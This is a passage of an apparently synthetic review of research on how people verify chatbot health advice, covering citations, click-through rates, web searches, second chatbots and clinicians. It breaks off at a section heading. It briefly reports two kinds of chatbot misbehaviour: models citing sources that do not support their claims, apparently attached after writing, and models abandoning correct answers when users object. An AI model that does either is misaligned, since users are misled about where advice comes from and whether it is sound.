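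The extra checks may also lead people to reject good advice. About 450 of them would be of correct answers. If one in twenty of those turned the user against the answer, people would reject 22 or 23 pieces of correct advice, which would nearly cancel out the 24 errors caught. Liao and Sundar's experiment included no true claims to check, so it can't show whether one in twenty is realistic.

Counting errors this way treats them all as equally harmful, which they aren't. A required check would make the most sense for answers about doses, stopping medication or whether to see a doctor, where an uncaught error can do the most harm. Liao and Sundar want health advice to come with checks that users can't easily ignore. According to Век, they consider a warm style fine when a chatbot is writing poems or jokes.

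Participants in their experiment asked only one question, so they had no chance to get tired of checking. Someone faced with a compulsory step after every answer may learn to click through it without reading, as many people do with cookie notices, or may move to a chatbot without one. Users are divided about the effort even when checking is optional. Respondents to Warren and colleagues' survey rated the statement "Fact-checking AI responses takes too much time" at 2.92 out of 5 on average, close to the middle of the scale.

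### Training before the error

Another approach is to prepare people before they see a false claim. Inoculation theory, which dates from the early 1960s, holds that people resist persuasion better if they have already seen a weakened version of the argument and practised answering it. In early experiments by the psychologist William McGuire, this practice protected people's beliefs better than reading statements supporting those beliefs.

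Szabó and colleagues built a chatbot that provides the practice and presented it in April 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. The chatbot, Forty, ran on GPT-4o and acted as a debating partner, drawing out users' own arguments against a misconception. In an online experiment with 65 people, the researchers compared it with two older methods (reading educational material, or researching and writing a refutation) and with a control condition that had no lesson.

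Every participant went through all four conditions, each on a different topic, such as binge drinking or the effect of exercise on mental health. In each lesson, participants rated on a 15-point scale how certain they were of a true claim, had the training, and rated the claim again. They then read a five-paragraph text, written in a professional style, that attacked the claim with misused citations, and gave a final rating. People who resisted the text well would be nearly as certain after reading it as before.

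Forty increased people's resistance to the misleading text. It did better than reading or writing only after the researchers adjusted for how susceptible each participant was at the start. That advantage is less secure than one that appears in the unadjusted averages, particularly with 65 people.

The misleading text came right after the training, so the result doesn't show how long the protection lasts. Szabó and colleagues note that inoculation usually works better after a delay, so the experiment may have understated the benefit. But the training's effect would have to last weeks or months to help someone who asks a chatbot an unexpected question.

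The test also differs from what chatbot users face. Participants began with a true belief on a known topic and had to keep it while reading an article that openly argued against it. A person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar symptom may have no belief to defend, and the error may be one sentence in an otherwise accurate answer. Training can't feasibly prepare people for every misconception, so it would have to teach a skill that carries over to new subjects, and the experiment did not test whether the training does this.

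Other evidence suggests that talking to a chatbot may not build such a skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They discussed their judgments with an AI system, then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average with the AI's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it had fallen by 15.3%.

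The items were news rather than health claims, and the AI discussed people's judgments with them instead of making them rehearse counterarguments, so Forty might avoid this decline. The decline is still a reason to test the effects of any training once people no longer have the chatbot. If people come to rely on the tutor's judgment, they may do well in the lessons and then be worse at noticing errors on their own.

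## Checking the sources that a chatbot cites

Many chatbots now link to sources in their health answers, so users can start there when checking a claim. A full check establishes whether the source exists, supports the chatbot's claim, is good evidence, and is still current. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, a citation alone often shows only that the source exists, and users may lack the time, database access, language skills or knowledge to check the rest.

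### Whether the source exists

A reader can check a cited source by opening the link or searching for the exact title. This matters most when a chatbot answers without searching the web, because it may then invent references. No chatbot in Tiller's audit produced a fully accurate reference list. If no search can find the title, that is a strong sign that the reference was invented. A dead link doesn't prove this, since pages move.

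Links from a web search are more likely to be real. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, collected the links that Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave for their test questions in summer 2024. Every page was real and relevant to its question.

A cited page may be real but written by another language model. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines. Answers with in-text citations had nine on average, so few users could check them all. *User First Intelligence* (2026) reports that a detector classed about 16% of the sources in that audit as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and AI-written pages can be accurate, but a page that repeats a model's error would seem to confirm it.

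### Whether it says what the chatbot says

A user who opens a cited source has to find the relevant passage, which may be one sentence in a long paper. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) splits chatbots' answers into individual statements and tests whether the cited pages support each one. A user can do the same with the statement they plan to act on.

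A working link does not guarantee that the source supports the chatbot's statement. The SourceCheckup project tested whether cited sources backed up the medical statements in models' answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the models used retrieval. Liu and colleagues had found in 2023 that AI search engines often made statements their sources did not support.

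Many medical papers are behind a paywall, so readers can see only the abstract, a summary of a few hundred words. An abstract usually gives the main finding but may leave out side effects, exact doses and how many people dropped out. If the chatbot's claim is about one of these, the abstract may neither confirm nor contradict it.

The cited page may not be where the chatbot got the claim, either. In an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote each answer, and the researchers then searched Google for pages that matched the text and attached them as citations. Links added this way show that someone has written about the subject, but not what the answer was based on. One person Kim and colleagues interviewed assumed that a citation meant the information had come from that source.

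### Whether it is good evidence, and still current

A cited page can match the chatbot's claim and still be weak evidence. *Utility of large language models as information tools for nursing care*, a comparison of chatbots on gout, sorts the chatbots' sources into clinical guidelines, systematic reviews, original research, specialist books, case reports and social media. In a systematic review, researchers search for all the studies on a question and weigh them together, so it is usually a better guide than any single study.

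To judge a single study, a lay reader needs to know who or what the researchers tested, how many there were and what they measured. A supplement that shrinks tumours in mice may do nothing in people. Small trials can also mislead by chance. For example, a trial might find that 7 out of 10 people improve on a supplement and 4 out of 10 on a placebo. Even if the supplement did nothing, a gap at least that large in either direction would turn up about one time in four.

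The last step is to check whether the advice has a newer version and whether the journal has retracted (withdrawn) the paper. If a chatbot cited the American Academy of Pediatrics' 2000 advice on delaying peanuts, the citation would pass the other three steps, because the document is real, supports the chatbot's claim and comes from an authoritative body. The reader would have to know or suspect that the advice had changed. Retraction notices appear on the journal's page and on PubMed, a free database of medical papers, but copies of the paper elsewhere may not carry them.

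### One claim about coffee

For *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) wrote two versions of a chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health. The formal version describes filtered coffee as "less atherogenic than boiled coffee", meaning less likely to cause fatty deposits in the arteries. Suppose a real chatbot made this claim and cited a Dutch trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1989.

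Searching PubMed for the title brings up the trial and its abstract. The researchers randomly assigned 107 young adults with normal cholesterol to drink four to six cups of boiled coffee a day, the same amount of filtered coffee, or no coffee for nine weeks. Cholesterol rose by about 0.5 millimoles per litre more in the boiled-coffee group than in the no-coffee group, while filtered coffee made no significant difference.

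The trial measured cholesterol, not arteries. High cholesterol promotes fatty deposits, so the chatbot's sentence about arteries is a reasonable inference, but it goes further than the paper. The friendly version of the conversation says that filtered coffee is less likely to "mess up your cholesterol levels", which is closer to the trial's finding. A reader who judged by vocabulary would probably have trusted the sentence about arteries more.

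The trial was randomised and done in people, but it was small and short, and its participants were young and healthy. A 65-year-old with high cholesterol can't tell from it how much the type of coffee matters at that age. A 2001 systematic review in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, which pooled 14 trials, is more useful. It found that unfiltered coffee raised total and LDL ("bad") cholesterol, that filtered coffee raised cholesterol very little, and that the increases were larger in people whose cholesterol was already high. The advice therefore matters more for this reader than for the people in the cited trial.

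That review is 25 years old, so the reader should look for a later one. A 2012 analysis of 12 trials again found larger increases in total cholesterol with unfiltered coffee. These trials support the claim about cholesterol, but they don't show that switching to filtered coffee prevents heart attacks. The chatbot linked only to the first paper, and a reader who didn't know about systematic reviews would probably have stopped there.

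### How often people open the links

The best record of how often people ordinarily click on cited sources is *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). Pew researchers tracked the browsing of 900 consenting US adults throughout March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and users clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

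The study may have missed some clicks, because the researchers collected only the first three sources in each summary. It also covers every kind of search, including many with nothing worth checking. People who see summaries may also ask different questions, but the gap in clicks on search results remained after the researchers accounted for each question's length and form.

MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* describes a leaked OpenAI file in which one popular page had 610,775 link displays and 4,238 clicks. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports a UK survey by Ipsos in which one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links. The survey was part of a study by a publishers' trade body, which has an interest in the subject. These figures and those from three experiments count different things:

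| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| MarTech | Displays of a link to one popular page that led to a click | 0.69% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits to a page with an AI summary that led to a click on a cited source | about 1% |
| Ding and colleagues | Answers with citations where the participant held the mouse over one | 9.8% |
| Reeves | ChatGPT users who say they click through | about 25% |
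| Kim and colleagues | Answers with sources where the participant opened at least one | 25.8% |
| Degachi and colleagues | Participants who opened at least one link in a conversation | 33% |

The click rate per link understates how often people check an answer with several links. If each of nine links independently had a 0.69% chance of a click, users would open at least one link in about 6% of answers. But MarTech reports that most other pages in the file had much lower rates, so the true share is probably below 6%.

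Being watched probably made people check more than they would at home, as in Yazan's experiment. When Kim and colleagues sat with 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT, the rate of clicking on sources was 63.8%, more than twice the rate in the team's online experiment. Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation, which showed the web address but not the page.

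### What opening a source does for accuracy

Kim and colleagues gave 308 US adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers, mostly general knowledge, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. Each question came with a prepared answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation and whether it included three links. Sunnie Kim also led the 2024 experiment on hedging, but this one tested different features. It shows how often participants ended up with the right answer:

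| What Theta's answer included | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. Because real chatbots nearly always explain their answers, the most relevant comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with sources. Adding sources raised people's accuracy on questions Theta got wrong by only about six percentage points, from 17.2% to 23.1%.

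When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Participants who opened a source spent about a minute longer on the question.

The researchers randomly assigned the links, but users chose whether to click them, so part of the difference may be that careful people click more. If clicking caused the whole difference, it cut the share of users who accepted the wrong answer from 75.8% to 63.0%, which means it stopped about 17% of those who would otherwise have accepted it. The first section's example assumed that 60% of checks would succeed. At 17%, 73 of its 100 users would accept the error rather than 56.

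This result came from good conditions, since the links were real and mostly led to accurate pages. But fewer than half of people in a pilot test had answered each question correctly, and a health question with a clear official answer may be easier to check. The chatbot was also wrong more often than current ones usually are, which may have made participants either more suspicious or more confused.

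As in Yazan's experiment, participants tended to be consistent in whether they checked sources. Of the 308, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened one on all four questions that included sources. Better links would not help most of these participants unless they also started opening them.

Participants could have spotted some of Theta's errors without opening a source, because three of its 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, more than two thirds of South Americans were said to live in Brazil, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants still agreed with the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

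### A friendly and a scientific chatbot

Degachi and colleagues used their coffee conversations to test whether a chatbot's manner affects how often people open its sources. In July 2025, 57 adults from the EU and UK each clicked through one of the two versions. The scientific chatbot used statistics and technical language, while the friendly one used humour, emojis and informal phrases. Both gave the same information in three answers, one of which contained an error. Each answer linked to two accurate sources, a page resembling a scientific journal and a popular article.

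Of the 57 participants, 38 opened no links. People who used the friendly chatbot did not differ significantly from the other group in how many different links they opened, but in the researchers' statistical model they loaded source pages more often, counting repeat visits. The chatbot's manner had no significant effect on how often participants agreed with it or answered true-or-false questions correctly afterwards.

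Health literacy seemed to change the pattern. Participants with low health literacy opened fewer links than those with high literacy when the chatbot was friendly, but more when it was scientific. The middle group opened the most in both cases. Degachi and colleagues suggest that people with low literacy found the technical language hard to follow and went to the sources for help. In Alhur and Alnasser's Saudi survey, by contrast, people who found AI answers hard work intended to check less.

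A sample of 57 is too small to settle this. The low-literacy group had 17 people, the middle group 18 and the high group 22, so each had only about ten people per chatbot. Only a third of participants opened any sources, so some of these comparisons probably depend on three or four people. Four participants loaded source pages more than 20 times each, accounting for at least 84 of the study's roughly 203 page loads. If most of those four were assigned to the friendly group by chance, that alone could have produced the difference.

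The statistical model also included too many combinations of persona, literacy and attitude to AI for so few people. By one of its estimates, the chatbot's manner could change the number of page loads by a factor of about 10³¹ for certain participants, a sign that the model was fitting a few unusual cases. Even a simple comparison of the two groups would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was very large, such as a rise from 33% to 70% in the share of people opening links. The failure to find an effect on accuracy is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

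The study is more informative about how often people opened links overall and why some didn't. Allowing for chance, probably between 22% and 46% of similar people would open a link in this task. Some participants had trouble moving between browser tabs, and others didn't want to leave the conversation. One wrote, "The reason I use an AI chatbot is to get information in one place."

Degachi and colleagues propose that chatbots use a warmer tone for confident answers and a more scientific tone for uncertain ones, at least for people with low health literacy. The evidence for this comes from only 17 people, and the change would make uncertain answers harder to understand for those who already struggle with them. They also suggest showing a short extract from the source beside the answer, which seems more promising because users would not have to leave the conversation. The extract would help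 users check whether the source supports the claim, but they would still have to judge whether the source is good evidence.

### Trust in links that nobody opens

A link can raise trust even if the user never opens it, because it suggests that someone other than the chatbot supports the claim and that the user could check. Ding and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, users who do check a link are already less trusting.

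In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions each and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The researchers report that citations raised trust even when they were random links from other participants' questions, though relevant ones raised it more. One citation raised trust as much as five. The researchers compared these groups as if the roughly 3,000 ratings were independent, although they came from only 303 people, so the differences are less certain than they appear.

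Trust was lower when participants had held the mouse over a citation. It averaged 7.55 for answers whose random citations they had checked this way, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. People who checked may already have been suspicious, or an irrelevant web address may have lowered their trust.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults real Google AI summaries on nine questions. Adding reference links raised trust on average, by about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. This increase was larger for people without a college degree. Participants who saw links also clicked more and spent more time on the results, so the links encouraged some scrutiny as well as trust.

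However, links did not significantly raise trust on the questions about health care and adult vaccines. They may still have had a small effect, since an effect on a single question is harder to detect than the average effect across questions. People may also have firmer opinions about vaccines than about inflation policy, in which case a link would affect their trust less.

Kim and colleagues' results give no sign that unopened links made people accept more errors. When Theta was wrong, participants who had sources and opened none answered correctly slightly more often than those who had no sources (24.2% against 19.5%), though that gap could be due to chance. Sources did make participants more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong (5.43 out of 7, against 4.92 with no sources or explanation).

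The studies' results may differ because they measured different things. Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted an answer, while Kim and colleagues recorded whether people adopted it. Kim and colleagues also used only real and mostly accurate sources, so their experiment can't show how invented links affect people's decisions. They suggest that such links could do harm by making a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

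## Checking with a search engine, a second chatbot or a clinician

A user who doesn't open a chatbot's links can still check its answer by searching the web, asking another chatbot or asking a clinician. How well such a check catches errors depends largely on how likely the second source is to make the same mistake.

### How people go about it

In four recent studies, researchers watched people look into health questions or collected people's own accounts of doing so. For *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* (Wardle, Urbani and Wang, 2025), researchers watched 27 adults in the eastern United States use Google, ChatGPT and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa in 2024. Each participant researched whether St John's wort, a herbal remedy, works for depression, and then a question of their own. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf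 AI Conversational Agents* (Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues, 2026), 15 people thought aloud as they asked a GPT-4o chatbot about imagined problems such as migraine or insomnia.

The other two studies relied on what people wrote. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care* (Kim, Parkhouse and Leung, 2026) analysed 291 Reddit posts from November 2024 to October 2025 by people who had used AI for their own health or that of someone they cared for. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* (Blease, Jones and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 patients and parents, 63 of whom had used AI in connection with the disease.

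These samples can't show how common a habit is. Wardle's team recruited acquaintances. Blease's team recruited through patient organisations, and three quarters of its participants had a degree. Reddit users post when they have something to report. The studies are more useful for showing how people check.

Many of Wardle's participants treated ChatGPT as a starting point, using it to get a quick summary or some keywords before going to Google. The more serious the health problem, the more likely they were to say they would compare several sources. More than half used information from AI tools that they didn't fully trust, because it gave them something to look up.

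Five of the 15 people in the study by Ramesh and colleagues compared the chatbot's answers with familiar websites such as Mayo Clinic or WebMD. Five preferred to test the chatbot before telling it much about themselves, opening with questions such as "what are migraines?" to see whether the answers matched what they already knew. This would expose a very poor chatbot, but models are most reliable on basic facts that thousands of web pages agree on, so a chatbot that defines migraine correctly may still give the wrong dose of a migraine drug.

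About half of Wardle's participants said they trusted an AI tool's answer more when it matched something they had seen or heard before. This is sensible if the earlier source was independent, but two sources that drew on the same mistaken pages can match and both be wrong.

### When a search finds the error

A web search works best when reliable pages appear near the top of the results and address the chatbot's claim directly. Someone who searches for the benefits of raw milk will quickly find health agencies' warnings. Searching is less useful for a claim that few reliable sources discuss, because the results may consist mostly of pages that repeat it. Researchers call this shortage of reliable sources a data void.

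The best evidence that searching can backfire comes from a study of news. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), Americans and professional fact-checkers judged whether the same popular, recently published articles were true. In the first of five experiments, the researchers encouraged a random half of about 3,000 people to search online before deciding. This raised the probability of rating a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points (19%), which implies a rise from about 30% to 36%.

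In three further experiments, people judged an article before and after searching. Belief in false articles rose by 22% in the first, by 18% when people searched three to six months after publication, and by 20% for articles about COVID-19. In the first of the three, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false. People may change their answers simply because they are asked twice, but that can't explain the result of the earlier experiment, which compared separate groups.

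In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the search results people saw. The increase in belief was concentrated among people who saw low-quality results. The researchers did not assign the results at random, so people who saw low-quality results may also have differed in other ways, such as how they worded their searches.

The wording of a search could be a particular problem for chatbot users. Aslett and colleagues explain that low-quality publishers repeat distinctive phrases so that people who search for them find their pages. One of Wardle's participants described copying keywords from ChatGPT to look for a better source. Searching for the invented condition "bixonimania" by name has the same problem, but searching for its symptoms would be more likely to turn up ordinary medical advice.

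By contrast, in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched videos containing false claims and then searched the internet. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9, and they also found the speakers less credible. They doubted the videos from the start, so they may have searched for reasons to reject them.

Most chatbot errors about health are probably easier to check than a two-day-old false news story, because official guidance on common conditions has been online for years. Aslett's results apply more to new supplements, recent scares and fabricated advice. But even with established facts, the first plausible search result can mislead users, as it seems to have done in Yazan's experiment.

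### The AI summary above the results

A person who uses Google to check a chatbot's health answer now usually sees an answer from a language model first. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). An AI Overview, written by Google's Gemini model, appeared for 96.4% of them. If the original answer also came from Gemini, reading the overview is close to asking the same model again.

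The overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five results from the ordinary search. They relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on government and academic sites. By standard criteria for judging health websites, their sources were slightly worse on four of six measures. The researchers estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations (plausible range 45% to 69%). When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. A parent who had already read this advice from a chatbot would have seen the overview appear to confirm it.

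The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against checklists that physicians had written for each question. For 2,065 questions, the checklist included a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained at least one such claim. The rate would be lower across all questions, because these were the ones where physicians foresaw a particular mistake. For emergencies, the overviews recommended care with the right urgency 94.9% of the time.

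Missing content was a bigger weakness. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but 21.6% for completeness, and 89% of the accuracy points they lost were for omissions. This is partly because the physicians wrote their checklists for longer answers than a search summary gives. But if a chatbot fails to mention that a supplement interacts with a common drug, a search summary that also omits the interaction gives the user no reason to doubt the chatbot.

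Overviews whose statements matched their sources were no more accurate than the others, and the 9% that cited nothing scored about as well as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may write mainly from its training or look for matching pages afterwards. In either case, an overview with eight links could reflect only one model's opinion. The researchers add that the citations may be out of date, and that their study can't distinguish between these explanations.

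In 2024, none of Wardle's participants stopped at Google's AI overview, and five said they skipped it. One remembered reports that Google's AI had told people to eat rocks. But overviews were new then, participants noted that they lacked sources, and a researcher was sitting beside the participants. Pew later recorded ordinary browsing and found that people clicked on search results less often when an AI summary appeared. Many searches that begin as a check of a chatbot's answer may therefore end with an AI summary.

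### Asking a second chatbot

Some people deliberately check one chatbot's answer against another's. One parent in the rare-disease survey used two or more AI tools this way, and a Reddit user reported that Gemini had suggested a disease that ChatGPT never mentioned. This check is less useful the more often the chatbots make the same mistakes.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 yes-or-no answers about health and 20 are wrong. A second chatbot that is also wrong 20% of the time, independently of the first, would disagree with 16 of the 20 wrong answers and expose them. But chatbots learn from much of the same text, so a popular falsehood may mislead both. If the second one repeats the first one's errors 60% of the time, it exposes only eight. It would also dispute some correct answers, as this comparison shows for two checkers that are each wrong on 20 of the 100 questions:

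| | Independent checker | Checker that repeats 60% of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers exposed | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct answers disputed | 16 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Wrong answers among those both agree on | 4 of 68 (6%) | 12 of 84 (14%) |

In an invented example where two chatbots each get 20% of answers wrong, agreement between them lowers the chance of an error to 6% if their mistakes are independent, but only to 14% if they share most of their mistakes. In both cases, half of the disputed answers are wrong, so disagreement tells the user that the question needs more work but not which chatbot to believe. The real overlap in mistakes probably varies by subject. It should be high for popular myths and low for random slips, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dose.

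One Reddit user reported that several AI systems kept suggesting the same diagnosis, which clinicians considered too rare to test for. Matching opinions from independent advisers would be strong evidence, but second and third opinions add much less when they come from chatbots that have learned from similar descriptions of the disease. In Yazan's experiment, consulting more AI pages was associated with higher accuracy, but this may have had more to do with the people than with the pages.

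Chatbots also judge health claims less accurately in some languages than in others. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, gave seven models 1,975 nutrition and health claims that UK or EU regulators had authorised for use on food, translated into 21 languages. The models classified about 97% of the claims as supported in English, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. At that rate, someone checking correct advice in Persian would be told it was wrong about one time in nine.

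Every claim in this test was true, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%. The test can't show whether the models would have rejected a false claim about a vitamin. The researchers' second test did include false claims. It used 9,088 public-health claims that journalists had checked, and error rates ranged from 28% to about 44%. In the collection these claims came from, about 63% of those labelled true or false were true, so answering "true" every time would have given an error rate of around 37%, lower than the weakest model's.

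The models in this audit included GPT-4.1 and several small ones that can run on a home computer. All are now old, and none had web access, which a chatbot would need to check a news claim. The differences in their results are still relevant to users choosing a second chatbot. Models did best on COVID-19 claims and on short statements attributed to a source, and worst on general health claims and the abstracts of scientific papers.

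### What a verdict does to the user

A second chatbot can also lead a user to give up a correct belief. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, asked 300 Americans to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). Participants then saw a supposed AI fact-checker's verdicts, five of which were wrong, and rated each statement again. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT, or a poor one that was vague, off-topic or argued for the opposite conclusion.

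Between 41% and 89% of participants moved towards the verdict, depending on the statement and the type of explanation. Between 10% and 57% switched between believing and disbelieving a statement, or took a side after having none. Poor explanations were about as persuasive as no explanation, although 42% of those who saw them complained about their quality.

Before seeing wrong verdicts on five statements, most participants had been right about three of them. When the verdicts came without an explanation, the majority stayed right on all three. With a poor explanation, the majority became wrong on one, and with a plausible explanation, on all three. The last case is closest to what a chatbot user would experience.

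Each participant rated the statements twice, and there was no control group that rated them again without seeing a verdict, so some of the change in ratings may have come from a second look. The verdicts were also wrong half the time, far more often than a good chatbot's would be. Participants had little at stake and could not look anything up. But the experiment does reproduce what happens when a user asks a second chatbot "Is this true?" and gets a confident reply. How much people said they trusted the system was only weakly related to how far their ratings moved, so feeling sceptical about AI may offer little protection.

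Even accurate explanations can fail to help people recognize misinformation. Peng, Meng and Ling (2024), in *The media literacy dilemma*, showed people two true and two false health articles, one of which claimed that cashews can replace prescription drugs for depression. Some participants also read ChatGPT's analysis of each article's persuasive tactics, after the researchers had removed any errors from the analysis. These participants rated the false articles more credible than people who had no help did (3.18 against 2.68 on a 5-point scale), and they did no better than that group on the true articles.

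The result is fragile, because only 31 people remained in the ChatGPT group after the researchers excluded 13 who had misunderstood its analyses. Participants read screenshots and could not ask follow-up questions. Peng and colleagues suggest that people may have distrusted ChatGPT or resented being told what to think. The analyses described how an article persuades, but readers who want to know whether cashews treat depression need to know whether the article's claim is true.

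### Asking a clinician

A clinician can catch errors that a search engine or second chatbot misses. Doctors and pharmacists can ask about symptoms the user left out, examine the patient and review the medication list. These checks are often the only way to discover that a generally correct answer is dangerous for this patient. Clinicians also learned medicine from different sources and by different methods than a chatbot, so they are less likely to repeat its mistakes, although an older doctor might give the same outdated advice.

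Many people can't see a clinician when they need to check a chatbot's answer. Reddit users described long waits, high costs, gaps in insurance and a lack of local services. One was trying to stay calm with a specialist appointment six weeks away, and another compared ChatGPT's $20 a month with the price of therapy. With waits that long, a user can act on a wrong answer before a clinician has a chance to correct it. People who use a chatbot because they can't see a doctor also have the fewest chances to find out that it was wrong.

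Users who do see a clinician may not mention the chatbot. Kim, Parkhouse and Leung found that some users hid the source of their information or brought it up indirectly because they expected clinicians to dismiss anything from AI. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 78.3% of respondents had not discussed AI-generated information with a clinician, but that figure includes people who had never used AI for the disease. If the 23 people who had discussed it were all users, 37% of the 63 users had raised it. Fourteen of the 23 found the clinician supportive and nine sceptical, so the fear of dismissal has some basis.

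This makes surveys of follow-up visits, such as KFF's, hard to interpret. If a patient reports only the symptoms, the doctor may still reach the right diagnosis. But the doctor can't correct bad advice about a supplement, a diet or stopping a drug if the patient doesn't mention it.

Other patients ask for tests that the chatbot suggested. One Reddit user sent clinicians a list of tests that ChatGPT and Gemini had proposed, and the clinicians ordered them. Another went to a laboratory for blood tests before seeing a doctor. A test can be a good check on a suggested diagnosis if someone with training chose it. Ordering many tests is riskier because laboratories usually set normal ranges so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside them. With 20 unrelated tests, a healthy person has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one abnormal result, which could seem to confirm the chatbot's suggestion.

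### Patients who check the doctor

Reddit users also used chatbots to check their doctors. They uploaded laboratory results to ask whether anyone had overlooked something, and compared the chatbot's reading with the doctor's. When the two conflicted, some took the question to the clinicians on r/AskDocs. One person who had used AI, searched Google and seen professionals was still confused about what might be causing the symptoms.

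People with rare diseases have good reason to look beyond their doctors. Respondents to the rare-disease survey had consulted an average of 7.3 professionals before getting the right diagnosis, and 37% had waited three years or more. One patient entered years of test results and notes into ChatGPT, which named the disease that a specialist later confirmed. Stories like this are persuasive, but people whose specialists ruled out the chatbot's suggestion have less reason to share theirs. Only 11 of the 115 respondents said AI had contributed to a formal diagnosis, although most had been diagnosed before chatbots were widely available.

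When chatbots discuss rare diseases, they also make mistakes that few patients could detect. One parent noticed that a chatbot had given the wrong number of exons (coding segments) for a gene and had confused two kinds of mutation in a genetic report. The parent caught these errors only because of unusual technical knowledge. Another family with the same report might have taken the chatbot's reading to their doctor as evidence that the doctor was wrong.

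### Testing a hypothesis or going round a closed loop

Respondents to Blease and colleagues wrote that they asked chatbots for sources, opened them, compared several AI tools and challenged the answers. The researchers interpret this in two ways. One is that users treat the chatbot's output "as a hypothesis to be tested rather than a conclusion to be accepted", and the researchers argue that clinicians and academics underestimate such patients. The other is that the checking may happen in a "closed informational loop" of AI systems and online sources, with no clinician involved.

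The first interpretation is based on a few written comments from an educated and highly engaged group. Wardle's participants described similar habits, but people in both studies were telling researchers about their own good practice, and Yazan's logs showed that people's accounts of checking can differ greatly from what they do. Testing a hypothesis also means looking for evidence that could prove it wrong, and someone who stops at the first source that repeats the claim has not done that, even if they use several tools.

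In reply to the second reading, Kim, Parkhouse and Leung say that their Reddit users also brought in information from clinicians. This is fair, but it only partly answers the worry. A user who asks ChatGPT to interpret a doctor's note gives it the doctor's opinion, but the doctor may never hear what ChatGPT concluded. Users can also check a chatbot against a separate source without a clinician, as one participant did by comparing its answer with a Mayo Clinic page. An AI Overview or an article written by a language model might not be a separate source.

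An experiment could decide between the two readings. If users test answers, checking should make them reject wrong answers much more often than correct ones, whereas if they are in a closed loop, it should raise their confidence in both. Researchers would need to give ordinary users a mixture of correct and incorrect health answers, record their beliefs before and after checking, and log every source they used. The errors should include some that web pages and other chatbots are likely to repeat, such as the old advice on peanuts, and some that they are not.

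A randomized experiment would show how much leaving out a clinician matters. One group could check with AI tools and the web, and another could also call a nurse. If the second group caught many more of the errors that AI tools and websites repeat, but about the same number of other errors, relying on those tools alone would be a real problem for outdated and popular falsehoods and a minor one for random mistakes. Researchers can't ethically leave sick people with false advice, so participants would have to be healthy or learn the truth straight afterwards. A study of real patients would have to wait for chatbots to make mistakes on their own, and clinicians would have to review the conversations quickly enough to step in.

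## Disputing the answer with the chatbot, and reporting it

A user who suspects an error can also challenge the chatbot directly. This takes a few seconds and needs no other source, and the chatbot often apologizes and gives a different answer. Chatbots sometimes correct themselves when a user objects, but they also abandon right answers, so a change of answer is weak evidence that the first one was wrong.

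### Ways of contesting an answer

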